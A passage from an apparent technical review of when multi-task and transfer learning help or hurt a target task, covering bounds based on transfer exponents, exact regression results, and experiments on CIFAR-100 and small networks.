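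In a later paper, *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), Hanneke and Kpotufe interpret the exponent $\rho$ as a measure of how much one task's data helps with another. When the two tasks have the same best function and similar noise, $n$ examples of the other task are worth about $n^{1/\rho}$ examples of the target task. If $\rho$ is 2, 10,000 examples are worth about 100. The exponent can also be below 1, for instance when the other task has more inputs near the decision boundary, and its examples are then worth more than the target's own.

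### Deriving the theorem

Suppose task 1 is the target, and each task has $n$ examples. Ramesh and Chaudhari order the tasks by their exponents towards the target, smallest first, with the target first. They then pool the data of the first $k$ tasks and choose the single function $\hat h_k$ with the lowest training error on this data. The theorem bounds the excess risk of $\hat h_k$ on the target.

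The proof starts from the definition of the exponent, which gives one inequality for each of the $k$ tasks. Averaging them gives

$$\mathcal E_1(h) \le \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \mathcal E_1(h_i^*) + \frac{c}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k \mathcal E_i(h)^{1/\rho_i},$$

where $\rho_i$ is the exponent from task $i$ to the target. Three steps simplify the second sum:

1. Replace every exponent by the largest, $\rho_{\max}$. This cannot lower the sum, because excess risks lie between 0 and 1.
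2. Replace each excess risk by the full risk $R_i(h)$, which is at least as large.
3. Apply Jensen's inequality, by which the average of these powers is at most the same power of the average risk.

The average risk over the $k$ tasks is the population risk on the pooled data, and the pooled dataset has $kn$ examples. The standard result for a single task therefore applies, with $kn$ in place of $n$. Writing $\hat R$ for the pooled training error, the bound becomes

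$$\mathcal E_1(\hat h_k) \le \underbrace{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \mathcal E_1(h_i^*)}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{c\left(\hat R(\hat h_k) + c'\sqrt{\frac{D+\ln(1/\delta)}{kn}}\right)^{1/\rho_{\max}}}_{\text{estimation}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $c'$ is another constant. The disagreement term is the average excess risk on the target of the functions that are best for each task. The estimation term reflects the limited amount of data.

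The last line of the published proof has $c/k$ in front of the estimation term, but the proof's own steps give $c$. They already use the factor $1/k$ to turn the sum into an average when applying Jensen's inequality. The extra factor is a mistake, because it would make the bound on the estimation error 100 times smaller if one dataset of 10,000 examples were split into 100 identical "tasks" of 100 examples each, even though pooling those tasks gives back the original dataset.

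An older bound has the same form without the extra factor. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008), in *Learning from Multiple Sources*, pool the $k$ tasks whose correct answers differ least from the target's. Their bound is the sum of the lowest error any function in the class can reach on the target, twice the average difference between the tasks, and an estimation term proportional to $\sqrt{D/(kn)}$, apart from logarithms. They also allow different numbers of examples per task. In a simulation with 100 tasks, choosing $k$ by the bound meant pooling few or no other tasks when the target had plenty of data, and many when it had little.

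### A worked example

Suppose all constants and exponents are 1, the training error is zero and the confidence term $\ln(1/\delta)$ is negligible. The target's own best function has an excess risk of 0 on the target, and the best functions for four other tasks have excess risks of 0.01, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.15 on it. Since the exponents are all equal, we can take the tasks in this order. The bound is then the average of the first $k$ excess risks, plus $\sqrt{D/(kn)}$.

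| Tasks pooled ($k$) | Disagreement | Estimation, $D/n = 0.01$ | Sum | Estimation, $D/n = 0.0001$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.0100 | **0.0100** |
| 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0707 | 0.0757 | 0.0071 | 0.0121 |
| 3 | 0.0100 | 0.0577 | **0.0677** | 0.0058 | 0.0158 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0500 | 0.0725 | 0.0050 | 0.0275 |
| 5 | 0.0480 | 0.0447 | 0.0927 | 0.0045 | 0.0525 |

With $D/n = 0.01$, the bound is lowest for three tasks. With a hundred times as much data per task, it is lowest for the target task alone, because pooling can then lower it by at most 0.01. The mistaken factor $1/k$ would make the bound in this second case lower for two tasks than for one.

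The example is simpler than the theorem's general case in two ways. First, the disagreement term grows steadily with $k$ when tasks are ordered by disagreement with the target. The theorem orders them by exponent, and a task with a small exponent can still have a large disagreement, so the term may not grow steadily. Second, the estimation term may not shrink as tasks are added, because the largest exponent applies to all the data, including the target's own. If the third task had an exponent of 2, the estimation term for three tasks would rise from 0.058 to 0.24, well above the 0.1 for the target alone. Ramesh and Chaudhari acknowledge that this dependence on the largest exponent looks pessimistic, but suggest that it may be a real limitation of pooling, since methods that use the tasks' data in stages can do better in some cases.

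### What a larger hypothesis class changes

A larger VC dimension $D$ raises the estimation term, which grows with $\sqrt{D}$. Ramesh and Chaudhari argue that it can also lower the disagreement term, because a larger class is more likely to contain functions that suit both the target and another task. Suppose that quadrupling $D$ in the example with $D/n = 0.01$ halves every disagreement. The bound is then lowest at four tasks instead of three, but its minimum rises from 0.068 to 0.111. If the number of examples also quadruples, the minimum falls to 0.061, which is below the smaller model's 0.068.

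A larger class of functions does not always reduce disagreement between tasks. If the class contains only one function, that function is the best available for every task, so the disagreement is zero. Tasks can disagree only when the class is large enough for their best functions to differ. Some conflicts remain however large the class is. If one task labels a photograph "yes" and another labels the same photograph "no", any single function of the photograph must be wrong on one of them. A model can satisfy both tasks only if its output can also depend on the task, for example because each task has its own head.

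In the bound of Crammer and colleagues, the disagreement term depends on the tasks' correct answers, not on the hypothesis class. A larger class lowers only a separate term, the lowest error that the class can reach on the target. The two bounds therefore have almost the same form, but only Ramesh and Chaudhari's connects the harm to capacity.

### When a higher bound means a higher error

A bound that rises when a task is added does not prove that the error rises. Suppose two functions are equally good on a second task, but one is also perfect for the target and the other is wrong on 15% of the target's inputs. The definition of the transfer exponent holds only if $h_2^*$ is the worse of the two, so the disagreement term for two tasks is 0.075 however much data there is. But the better function has the lowest average risk over both tasks. With enough pooled data, training will find it or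 something nearly as good, and the actual excess risk on the target will tend to zero.

Proving harm requires a lower bound on the error of joint training that exceeds an upper bound on the error of training alone. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the largest gap between training error and population risk for any function in the class when $k$ tasks are pooled. The average population risk of the jointly trained function $\hat h_k$ is then within $2\varepsilon_k$ of the lowest possible. Suppose every function this close to the lowest average risk has an excess risk of at least $\eta$ on the target. Joint training then has an excess risk of at least $\eta$ on the target, while training on the target alone has at most $2\varepsilon_1$, so joint training hurts the target if $\eta > 2\varepsilon_1$. Ramesh and Chaudhari's theorem does not assume that functions with low average risk have a minimum excess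 risk on the target.

*The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) calculates the exact error in a simple case, rather than a bound. The target task is to separate two classes of numbers, normally distributed around −5 and 5 with a standard deviation of 10. In the other task, both classes lie 1.6 higher. A standard classifier places its threshold halfway between the estimated averages of the two classes. With 100 target examples and none from the other task, the error is 30.94%. Adding 28 examples from the other task lowers it to 30.93%, but adding more than about 64 raises it above 30.94%, and it approaches 31.08% as more are added.

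The changes are tiny, but they show that pooling can help at first and then hurt. Extra examples make the estimated threshold less variable, but they also pull it towards the other task's ideal threshold. De Silva and colleagues also calculated a standard upper bound on the error for the same problem. With 100 examples, the bound exceeds 2, so it guarantees nothing, and it does not follow the fall and rise of the true error.

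They found the same pattern in image networks trained to distinguish birds from cats, with rotated copies of such pictures as the other task. For small rotations, adding more rotated pictures kept lowering the error on upright ones. For rotations of 60 and 135 degrees, the error was higher with twenty rotated pictures per upright one than with fewer.

The harm in the threshold example comes from weighting all examples equally. A larger hypothesis class would not remove it, because the two tasks favour different answers for the same numbers between their ideal thresholds. De Silva and colleagues showed that if the learner knows which examples belong to the target task and weights the two sets suitably, the other task's data always lower the target error, even with the same hypothesis class.

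Khan proved a lower bound that does depend on capacity. It measures the harm in the first section's bit-budget example by the log-loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. If the shared representation retains at most $C$ bits about the input, then the log-losses of all tasks add up to at least

$$H(Y_1,\dots,Y_T) - C,$$

where the entropy $H$ is the number of bits needed, on average, to specify all the tasks' correct answers together. Labels that depend on one another have a lower joint entropy, so related tasks can use the same bits.

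For example, four yes-or-no tasks whose answers are balanced, independent and fully determined by the input have a joint entropy of 4 bits. If the network's representation can hold only 3 bits, the total log-loss is at least 1 bit, which implies an average error rate of at least about 4%. A network with the same limit could learn any one of the tasks alone without error. If the four tasks were instead two pairs, with identical labels within each pair, their joint entropy would be 2 bits and the same representation could hold the answers to all four.

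The four independent tasks do worse because they compete for a limited number of bits, but an ordinary network has no explicit limit on the number of bits in its representation.

### Twenty tasks from one image collection

Ramesh and Chaudhari looked for competition between tasks in CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. They used an existing version, Coarse-CIFAR100, which groups the classes into 20 categories, such as aquatic mammals and food containers. Each category is one task, in which the network chooses among the category's five classes. The joint networks have 3.6 million weights, with a shared encoder and one head per task. The single-task baselines use the same encoder design.

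Ramesh and Chaudhari trained a network on each pair of tasks and compared its accuracy on each task with that of a network trained on that task alone. In most pairs, the tasks helped each other. But "Food Container" did best when trained alone, since nearly every partner lowered its accuracy, and "Aquatic Mammals" lowered the accuracy of most tasks trained with it. Ramesh and Chaudhari treat these gains and losses as a proxy for the transfer exponent, but a change in accuracy also reflects disagreement between tasks, the amount of data and chance.

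In another experiment, they added the tasks one at a time in a fixed order, training a network from scratch at each step with 100 images per class. Accuracy on most tasks rose overall as more were added, but not steadily. "Man-made Outdoor" did well with 11 tasks, fell sharply when the twelfth was added, recovered with the fourteenth and fell again with the seventeenth.

Some of this variation is probably noise. The average accuracy over all 20 tasks had a standard deviation of 0.38 points across five resampled training sets. If the tasks varied independently, the standard deviation for a single task would be about 1.7 points. The chart of results also exaggerates competition, because it marks an accuracy as poor whenever it is below the median for that task, and about half the results would be below the median even if all the variation were random. A large drop like the one for "Man-made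 Outdoor" may be real, but confirming it would require repeated runs with the same tasks.

On average, joint training on all 20 tasks still beat separate training. The table also includes Split-CIFAR100, which divides the same 100 classes into 20 tasks by their order in the label list instead of by category.

| Tasks | Images per class | Trained alone | Trained jointly | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
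| Coarse-CIFAR100 | 100 | 65.34% | 69.05% | 3.71 |
| Coarse-CIFAR100 | 500 | 80.72% | 83.19% | 2.47 |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 100 | 80.04% | 87.93% | 7.89 |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 500 | 91.90% | 95.38% | 3.48 |

The gains in percentage points shrink with more data, as the estimation term would suggest. As a share of errors, however, the benefit for Coarse-CIFAR100 does not shrink. Joint training removed 11% of the errors with 100 images per class and 13% with 500. Unlike in the worked example, there is no sign that the average gain turns into a loss. The comparison may favour joint training slightly, because Ramesh and Chaudhari tuned the training settings on a joint network and reused them for the single-task networks. The grouping of classes also made a large difference. With 100 images per class, the gain for Split-CIFAR100 was twice that for Coarse-CIFAR100, although the photographs and the encoder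 were the same.

These experiments fit the theorem only loosely. The theorem concerns one function trained on pooled data, while the networks have a separate head for each task. A function that distinguishes dolphins from whales has no natural error rate on bottles and cups, so the disagreement between two such tasks is undefined unless their classes are paired arbitrarily. The bound is also too large to predict anything here. If the VC dimension is close to the number of weights, 50,000 training images give $\sqrt{D/(kn)} \approx 8.5$.

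The experiments also cannot show that limited capacity caused the losses, because all the joint networks were the same size. These networks reached almost zero training error on every set of tasks, so they had enough weights to fit all the training labels. They may still have lacked the capacity to learn features that work well on new images, but other explanations are equally possible. Training on the other tasks' images may have led the encoder to learn features that are less useful for food containers. Adding tasks also changed the training procedure, because each update used only 16 images, so with 20 tasks the average task contributed less than one image per update. Testing the role of capacity would require training both the joint networks and the single-task baselines at several sizes and checking whether the losses disappear at larger sizes.

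### Varying the size of the network

In *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the width of very small networks. They used four yes-or-no tasks, A1, A2, B1 and B2, and trained a separate network on each pair of an A task and a B task. The shared layer had 1 to 20 hidden units, and they repeated each training run 100 times with different random seeds. A1 and B1 were easy, and networks trained on that pair always learned both perfectly when they had two or more hidden units. The table shows the average training accuracy on the two harder tasks, A2 and B2.

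| Hidden units | A2, trained with B1 | A2, trained with B2 | B2, trained with A1 | B2, trained with A2 | Runs with near-zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 76% | 74% | 76% | 0% |
| 3 | 96% | 88% | 95% | 86% | 0% |
| 4 | 99% | 98% | 99% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 to 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With three units, each hard task had markedly lower training accuracy when its partner was also hard, but with seven units the difference disappeared. A shortage of examples cannot explain lower accuracy on the training data, though optimisation may explain part of it. With four units, 53% of the runs reached near-zero loss, so good weights exist at that width and the other runs failed to find them. Increasing the width therefore gives the tasks more capacity and also makes training easier.

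The paper's own measure of incompatibility comes from a test in quantum physics. Score each answer +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and let $E_{ij}$ be the average product of the scores on tasks $A_i$ and $B_j$ when they are trained together. If a network's answers on a task do not depend on which partner it was trained with, then

$$S = E_{11}+E_{12}+E_{21}-E_{22}$$

lies between −2 and 2. To see why, write the contribution of one input as $A_1(B_1+B_2)+A_2(B_1-B_2)$. One of the brackets is always zero and the other is 2 or −2. The average value of $S$ was 2.31 with three units and 2.00 with seven or more. With two units it was only 1.74, even though the accuracies on the hard tasks were much lower, so a value below 2 does not mean that the network has enough room. A value above 2 shows that the answers depend on the partner, but not why. Wu, Zhao and colleagues infer that capacity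 is an important cause from the way the excess disappears as networks grow, and they report similar patterns in larger image and language models.

Studies of larger networks give mixed results. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiments, wider networks had less interference and more positive transfer, though each further increase in width helped less. In *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022), joint training on a set of language-understanding tasks lowered the average score of the language model T5-Small but raised that of the larger T5-Base. Both models had been trained on large amounts of text beforehand, so the larger one may have benefited from better initial features as well as more parameters.

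*Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023) examined a pair of tasks on graph data and found that widening the model did not remove the harm. The pair was already known to show negative transfer, so the experiment does not show how common such cases are. The scores below are F1 scores on the target task, where higher is better.

| Width | Trained jointly | Trained alone | Loss from joint training |
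|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 24.8 | 46.3 | 21.5 |
| 64 | 25.5 | 46.3 | 20.8 |
| 128 | 28.8 | 47.0 | 18.2 |
| 256 | 32.4 | 43.3 | 10.9 |
| 512 | 27.7 | 42.9 | 15.2 |
| 1,024 | 26.5 | 43.3 | 16.8 |
| 2,048 | 19.7 | 43.6 | 23.9 |

The loss halved between widths of 32 and 256, which fits a capacity explanation, but then it more than doubled. A wider network of the same design can compute everything a narrower one can, so limited capacity cannot explain why the joint score fell from 32.4 to 19.7, and the cause must lie in the data or the training.

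## Two regression tasks worked out exactly

For linear regression, researchers can calculate the exact error of joint training, not just a bound on it. They can then say when a second task's data help or hurt, and how this depends on capacity. In this section, capacity means the width of the shared layer.

### Why the shared layer has to be narrow

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, analysed a network with two linear layers. The encoder multiplies an input of $p$ numbers by a matrix $B$ with $r$ columns, and the head of task $t$ is a list $a_t$ of $r$ weights. Each task therefore ends up with $p$ coefficients, $Ba_t$. Training minimises

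$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert X_t B a_t - y_t \rVert^2,$$

where the rows of $X_t$ are the task's inputs and $y_t$ holds the correct outputs.

If the width $r$ is at least the number of tasks $T$, the tasks have no effect on one another. The proof has three steps:

1. The training error on task $t$ depends only on $Ba_t$. It cannot be lower than the error of the task's own least-squares solution $\hat\theta_t$, which is the single-task baseline. The total error is therefore at least the sum of the baselines' errors.
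2. A network with $T$ columns can reach that sum. Column $t$ holds $\hat\theta_t$, and head $t$ gives this column a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0.
3. The total reaches its minimum only if every task reaches its own. When each task has a unique least-squares solution, every optimal joint network therefore makes the same predictions as the baselines.

This is the same effect as in the VC-dimension formula for linear encoders, where sharing saves nothing until tasks outnumber features. The proof leaves out two ways the tasks can affect each other. First, a task with fewer than $p$ examples has many equally good solutions, and the other tasks may affect which one training finds. Second, a penalty on large weights links the tasks at any width, because tasks that use the same column can keep their weights smaller.

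A narrower layer forces the tasks to share columns, which can hurt them. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the ideal coefficients of the $T$ tasks are at right angles to one another, and each task trained alone has zero error. The lowest total error of a joint network with $r$ columns is $T - r$, which is 3 for ten tasks and seven columns.

The no-transfer result extends to networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. If the shared layer is wide enough to hold all the single-task networks side by side, the joint network can match every baseline. So if joint training hurts a task in a network that wide, the cause must be the solution that training finds.

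Wu and colleagues also varied the width of an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, on six text-classification tasks. The best widths for the single-task networks added up to 1,205, while the joint network did best at a width of 100. Joint training reportedly raised accuracy from 76.4% to 96.0% on one set of film reviews and from 82.3% to 90.8% on another. These gains are less convincing because the second set extends the first and the paper describes splitting the data at random, so some test sentences from one task were probably in the other's training data. On the other four tasks, average accuracy fell from 84.3% to 83.5%.

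### Less variance, more bias

*Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) works out the case of two tasks and a width of 1. The encoder is then a single list of $p$ coefficients, and each head is a number that rescales it. The source task has $n_1$ examples and true coefficients $\beta_1$, and the target task has $n_2 > p$ examples and true coefficients $\beta_2$. The outputs of both tasks contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

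Each task's true coefficients are the sum of a common part and a task-specific random part. If the common part is large enough, both tasks need the shared list at almost the same scale, so the two heads come out nearly equal. The network is then almost equivalent to pooling, which fits one list of coefficients to all $n_1+n_2$ examples. In the latest version of the work, *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) leave out the heads and analyse pooling directly.

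The pooled coefficients $\hat\beta$ differ from the target's true coefficients by

$$\hat\beta - \beta_2 = (X_1^\top X_1 + X_2^\top X_2)^{-1}\left[X_1^\top X_1(\beta_1-\beta_2) + X_1^\top\varepsilon_1 + X_2^\top\varepsilon_2\right],$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the noise in the two tasks' outputs. The term with $\beta_1-\beta_2$ is a bias, because the source data pull the coefficients towards the source's own. The noise terms cause variance, which falls as source examples are added.

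Let $N = n_1+n_2$, let $w = n_1/N$ be the source's share of the data, and let $2\mu^2$ be the expected squared distance between $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. For independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and large $p$, the target's excess risk is close to

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2 p}{N-p}}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{2\mu^2\left[w^2 + w(1-w)\frac{p}{N-p}\right]}_{\text{bias}}.$$

The target has no bias when trained alone, and its excess risk is $\sigma^2p/(n_2-p)$. The term $2\mu^2w^2$ is the capacity term from the report's first section. A second column would remove it, along with any benefit from the source.

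### Three regimes

If $n_2$ is at least $3p$, two thresholds on $\mu^2$ determine the effect of the source data:

| Size of $\mu^2$ | Effect on the target |
|---|---|
| At most $\dfrac{\sigma^2p}{2(n_2-p)}$ | Any amount of source data helps |
| Between the two thresholds | Source data help up to a certain amount, then hurt |
| At least $\dfrac{\sigma^2n_2}{2(n_2-p)}$ | Any amount of source data hurts |

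The lower threshold comes from the case of unlimited source data. Pooling then returns the source's true coefficients, so the excess risk on the target is the squared distance between the two tasks' true coefficients, $2\mu^2$. Pooling beats training on the target alone only if $2\mu^2$ is below $\sigma^2p/(n_2-p)$.

The upper threshold comes from the effect of the first few source examples. For the target, the difference in coefficients acts like extra noise of variance $2\mu^2$ in each source example. Adding one reading to an unweighted average of many makes the average worse if the new reading has more than about twice the noise variance of the others. A source example exceeds this limit when $2\mu^2$ is greater than $\sigma^2$, and the factor $n_2/(n_2-p)$ corrects for the number of coefficients.

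If $n_2$ is below $3p$, the formula also allows cases just above the upper threshold where a few source examples hurt slightly, a larger number help, and an even larger number hurt again.

Yang and colleagues simulated the case $p = 100$, $n_2 = 300$ and $\sigma = 1/2$, for which the excess risk of training alone is $0.25 \times 100/200 = 0.125$. The thresholds are $\mu = 0.25$ and $\mu \approx 0.43$. The formula gives the following excess risks for the four values of $\mu$ that they simulated:

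| Source examples | $\mu=0.2$ | $\mu=0.3$ | $\mu=0.35$ | $\mu=0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.093 | 0.106 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| 200 | 0.080 | 0.102 | 0.116 | 0.152 |
| 300 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 0.124 | 0.172 |
| 1,000 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.169 | 0.266 |
| Unlimited | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.405 |

At $\mu = 0.2$, the source always helps, but the benefit peaks at around 700 examples. At $\mu = 0.3$, the risk is lowest at about 200 source examples and rises above 0.125 after about 836. At $\mu = 0.35$, the source starts to hurt after about 319 examples, and at $\mu = 0.45$ it hurts from the start. The simulated risks match the formula closely, even though the formula is exact only in the limit of large $p$.

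The 2025 version keeps both thresholds but multiplies $\mu^2$ by the average variance of the inputs, which is 1 in this example. Its introduction lists $\mu = 0.2$ among the cases where too much source data hurts, but its theorem implies that the source always helps at that value. The introduction also calls $\mu$ the distance between the coefficients, but the calculations use a squared distance of $2\mu^2$, so the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.43 correspond to actual distances of about 0.35 and 0.61.

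Yang and colleagues proved that choosing the better of pooling the data and training on the target data alone comes within a constant factor of the lowest worst-case error any method can achieve. Weighting the source data can do better than either option. Zhang and Li derived optimal weights for a related method, ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. When predicting lipid traits from genetic data and colorectal cancer from gut bacteria, their weighted methods consistently beat ridge regression on the target data alone and on the pooled data.

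With more than two tasks, the best width can switch abruptly from one column to as many columns as tasks. Yang and colleagues considered $T$ tasks that have the same $n$ inputs but different coefficients. For inputs of variance 1, each column beyond the first lowers the average bias by $\mu^2/T$ and raises the average variance by $\sigma^2p/(T(n-p))$. A single column is therefore best if $\mu^2$ is below $\sigma^2p/(n-p)$. If $\mu^2$ is above that value, every width below $T$ is worse on average than separate training. This switch depends on the tasks differing equally in all directions. When tasks are more varied, wider networks can divide their columns less evenly among them.

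### Similar coefficients, different inputs

The thresholds assume that both tasks' inputs vary in the same way. If they vary in different directions, the distance between the coefficients is not enough to determine whether the source helps. A task's data provide little information about the coefficient of an input that barely changes, so the source has most influence on the coefficients of inputs that vary a lot in its data.

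A case with two inputs shows how much this can matter. Suppose each task has 100 examples with noise of variance 1, and both of the target's inputs have variance 1. The target's coefficients are (1, 1) and the source's are about (1.14, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.998. The table gives the approximate excess risk on the target after pooling with each of three sources, which differ only in their input variances.

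| Variances of the source's inputs | Variance | Bias | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 and 10 | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

Pooling with the source that has variances of 10 and 0.1 hurts because its data largely determine the estimate of the one coefficient that differs between the tasks. With the variances swapped, the source has almost no influence on that estimate, and pooling halves the error.

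If the coefficients are equal, there is no bias and pooling always helps, but a mismatch in the inputs can still change how much it helps. Yang and colleagues compared sources whose input variances are raised in some directions and lowered by the same factors in others. This mismatch increases the benefit when the source has fewer examples than the target and reduces it when the source has more. The source and target in the table have equal numbers of examples, so the mismatch does not change the variance column.

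Wu and colleagues simulated a larger case with 100 inputs. Each task's inputs varied about 100 times as much along ten directions as along the rest. Two source tasks had identical coefficients, with a cosine similarity of about 0.96 to the target's. The source whose inputs varied most along the same ten directions as the target's improved performance on the target. The source whose inputs varied most along ten other directions reduced performance when that source had few examples and improved it when it had many. They explain that estimating the coefficients that matter to the target takes far more data from the mismatched source.

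The gains in this simulation probably also reflect incomplete training. According to the paper's appendix, the target had 9,000 examples with noise-free outputs, so an exact least-squares fit would have found its true coefficients without any source.

Wu and colleagues also give a condition under which a large source is guaranteed to be useful. It involves the condition number $\kappa$ of the target's inputs, which is the ratio between how much they vary in their most and least variable directions, measured in standard deviations. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the two tasks' coefficients. If

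$$c = \kappa \sin\varphi \le \tfrac13$$

and the source has enough examples, the relative error in the target's coefficients is at most

$$6c + \frac{1}{1-3c}\cdot\frac{\lVert\varepsilon_2\rVert}{\lVert X_2\beta_2\rVert}.$$

The last fraction is the ratio of noise to signal in the target's outputs. The proof assumes the source has so much data that the shared coefficients point almost exactly in the source's direction. The number of source examples needed grows as fast as $1/c^4$, and it also grows with the condition numbers of both tasks' inputs.

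The condition is strict when the target's inputs vary unevenly. The largest allowed angle is 19 degrees when $\kappa = 1$ but only about 0.2 degrees when $\kappa = 100$. The simulated example does not meet the condition, since its $\kappa$ is about 100 and $\sin\varphi$ is 0.28, which makes $c$ about 28. The result is also only an upper bound on the target's error, so it can prove that the source helps only when training the target alone gives an error above that bound. This is most likely when the target has little data.

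To align the tasks better, Wu and colleagues gave each task an extra matrix that transforms its inputs before they reach the shared layer. This raised accuracy on 13 of 15 pairs of the text-classification tasks, by up to 4.1%. The matrices add parameters for each task, so better alignment may not explain the whole gain. But Yang and colleagues found that the gain was larger when the source had more data relative to the target, which fits their result that a mismatch does more harm then.

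### What carries over to classifiers

Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons*, found a similar threshold for perceptrons, which apply a fixed function to a weighted sum of the inputs. They studied a simpler form of transfer than joint training, in which they train one model on the source task, copy a fraction of its weights into the target's model, and fit the remaining weights to the target's data.

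Let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity between the true weights of the two tasks, and let $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_t$ be the numbers of source and target examples per input. For regression with squared error and no penalty on the weights, copying helps exactly when

$$\rho > 1 - \frac{\mathbb E[\phi(z)^2]-\mathbb E[z\phi(z)]^2}{2\,\mathbb E[z\phi(z)]^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_t-1}-\frac{1}{\alpha_s-1}\right),$$

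where $\phi$ is the function that produces the outputs, $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, and both $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_t$ are above 1. The condition requires the squared distance between the two tasks' best linear fits to be smaller than the reduction in variance from using the source's weights. With unlimited source data, it matches Yang and colleagues' lower threshold. If the target has more examples than the source, copying never helps.

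For ReLU outputs with $\alpha_t = 2$ and $\alpha_s = 4$, the best fraction of weights to copy jumps from 0 to 1 as $\rho$ rises past the threshold of about 0.67. The lowest achievable error still changes smoothly.

For yes-or-no classification, Dhifallah and Lu proved only a sufficient condition for copying to help. With the same amounts of data, the condition holds if $\rho$ is above about 0.85. In most of the settings they simulated, copying stopped helping once $\rho$ fell below the condition's threshold. Simulations with other loss functions and with a penalty on the weights showed a similar jump.

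Lee and Ndirango (2019), in *Generalization in multitask deep neural classifiers*, studied joint training using methods from the statistical physics of disordered materials. Their networks had shared layers and one classification head per task, and learned from labels produced by "teacher" networks. They measured how related two tasks were by the overlap between the input directions the two teachers used, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They also varied the amount of noise in each teacher's labels.

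In the experiments, a related second task with clean labels helped the main task most. An unrelated task with clean labels hurt it, while an unrelated task with noisy labels had little effect. With 100 examples of the main task, adding more clean examples of an unrelated task increased the harm. Deeper networks with ReLU units behaved the same way, but benefited only when the tasks were more closely related.

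The theory explains only part of this. It predicts that a weakly related task with clean labels does harm, because such a task strongly affects the shared layer. But it predicts no effect when the tasks have no overlap, while the experiments found harm. Lee and Ndirango cite the result for weakly related tasks to explain both cases. The calculation also assumes that the network's starting weights already line up with the teacher's directions, which is not true of ordinary random weights.

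These results are consistent with the proof that a wide enough shared layer prevents transfer. The proof applies at the lowest training error, while Lee and Ndirango compare networks at the point in training where their error on new data is lowest. Before training finishes, tasks can affect each other at any width.

### Limits of linear models

In Yang and colleagues' model, the target task has more examples than coefficients, but many modern networks have more weights than training examples. The exact formula for the bias also assumes Gaussian inputs, though Yang and colleagues conjecture that it holds for other input distributions.

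A larger difference is that linear models work with fixed inputs, while a neural network learns its own features. Two tasks can have very different coefficients on an image's raw pixels and still need the same edge detectors. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, therefore define similarity by the features a network has learned. They prove, in a model of deep linear networks, that transfer beats training from scratch when those features represent the target task well.

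The trade-off between bias and variance also seems to appear in networks that learn features. Yang and colleagues trained joint networks on text-classification tasks with 1,000 target examples and between 100 and 3,000 source examples, and again found that the source data could help or hurt. In 15 such cases, adding source data gradually and stopping when performance dropped took 65% less computation than ordinary training, with no loss of accuracy. This procedure can be used without knowing $\mu$ or $\sigma$, provided there is enough held-out target data to detect the drop.

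## Why data alone cannot always show which tasks to combine

In Yang and colleagues' model, whether a source helps or hurts depends on how far its true coefficients are from the target's, which the learner does not know. With one source, the learner can train with and without it and compare the results on held-out data. With 100 sources, there are $2^{100}$ combinations to compare, and the target may have few or no examples of its own to compare them on. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* that in general no method can reliably find a good combination from the data alone.

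### Tasks that share a best classifier

The setting has many source tasks and one target task. All are yes-or-no classification tasks, and the VC dimension of the hypothesis class is fixed. One function in the class, $h^*$, is the best classifier for every task. The tasks differ only in how often each input appears and how noisy the labels are.

This setting removes the kinds of harm described in the last two sections. The disagreement and capacity terms in Ramesh and Chaudhari's bound are both zero, because a single function is best for every task. A negative result is stronger under such favourable conditions, because if no method can guarantee success when all tasks share a best classifier, none can guarantee it over a wider range of cases that also includes tasks with different best classifiers.

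A parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1 describes the label noise. Each task $t$ must satisfy

$$P_t(h \ne h^*) \le C_\beta\,\mathcal E_t(h)^\beta$$

for every classifier $h$ in the class, where $C_\beta$ is a constant. The left side is the share of inputs on which $h$ and $h^*$ give different answers, and $\mathcal E_t(h)$ is the excess risk of $h$. Suppose the answer of $h^*$ matches the label at least 60% of the time for every input. Each disagreement with $h^*$ then costs at least 20 percentage points of accuracy on that input, so the condition holds with $\beta = 1$ and $C_\beta = 5$. If the labels of some inputs are close to coin flips, a classifier can disagree with $h^*$ there at almost no cost, and $\beta$ is smaller. Every task satisfies the condition with $\beta = 0$.

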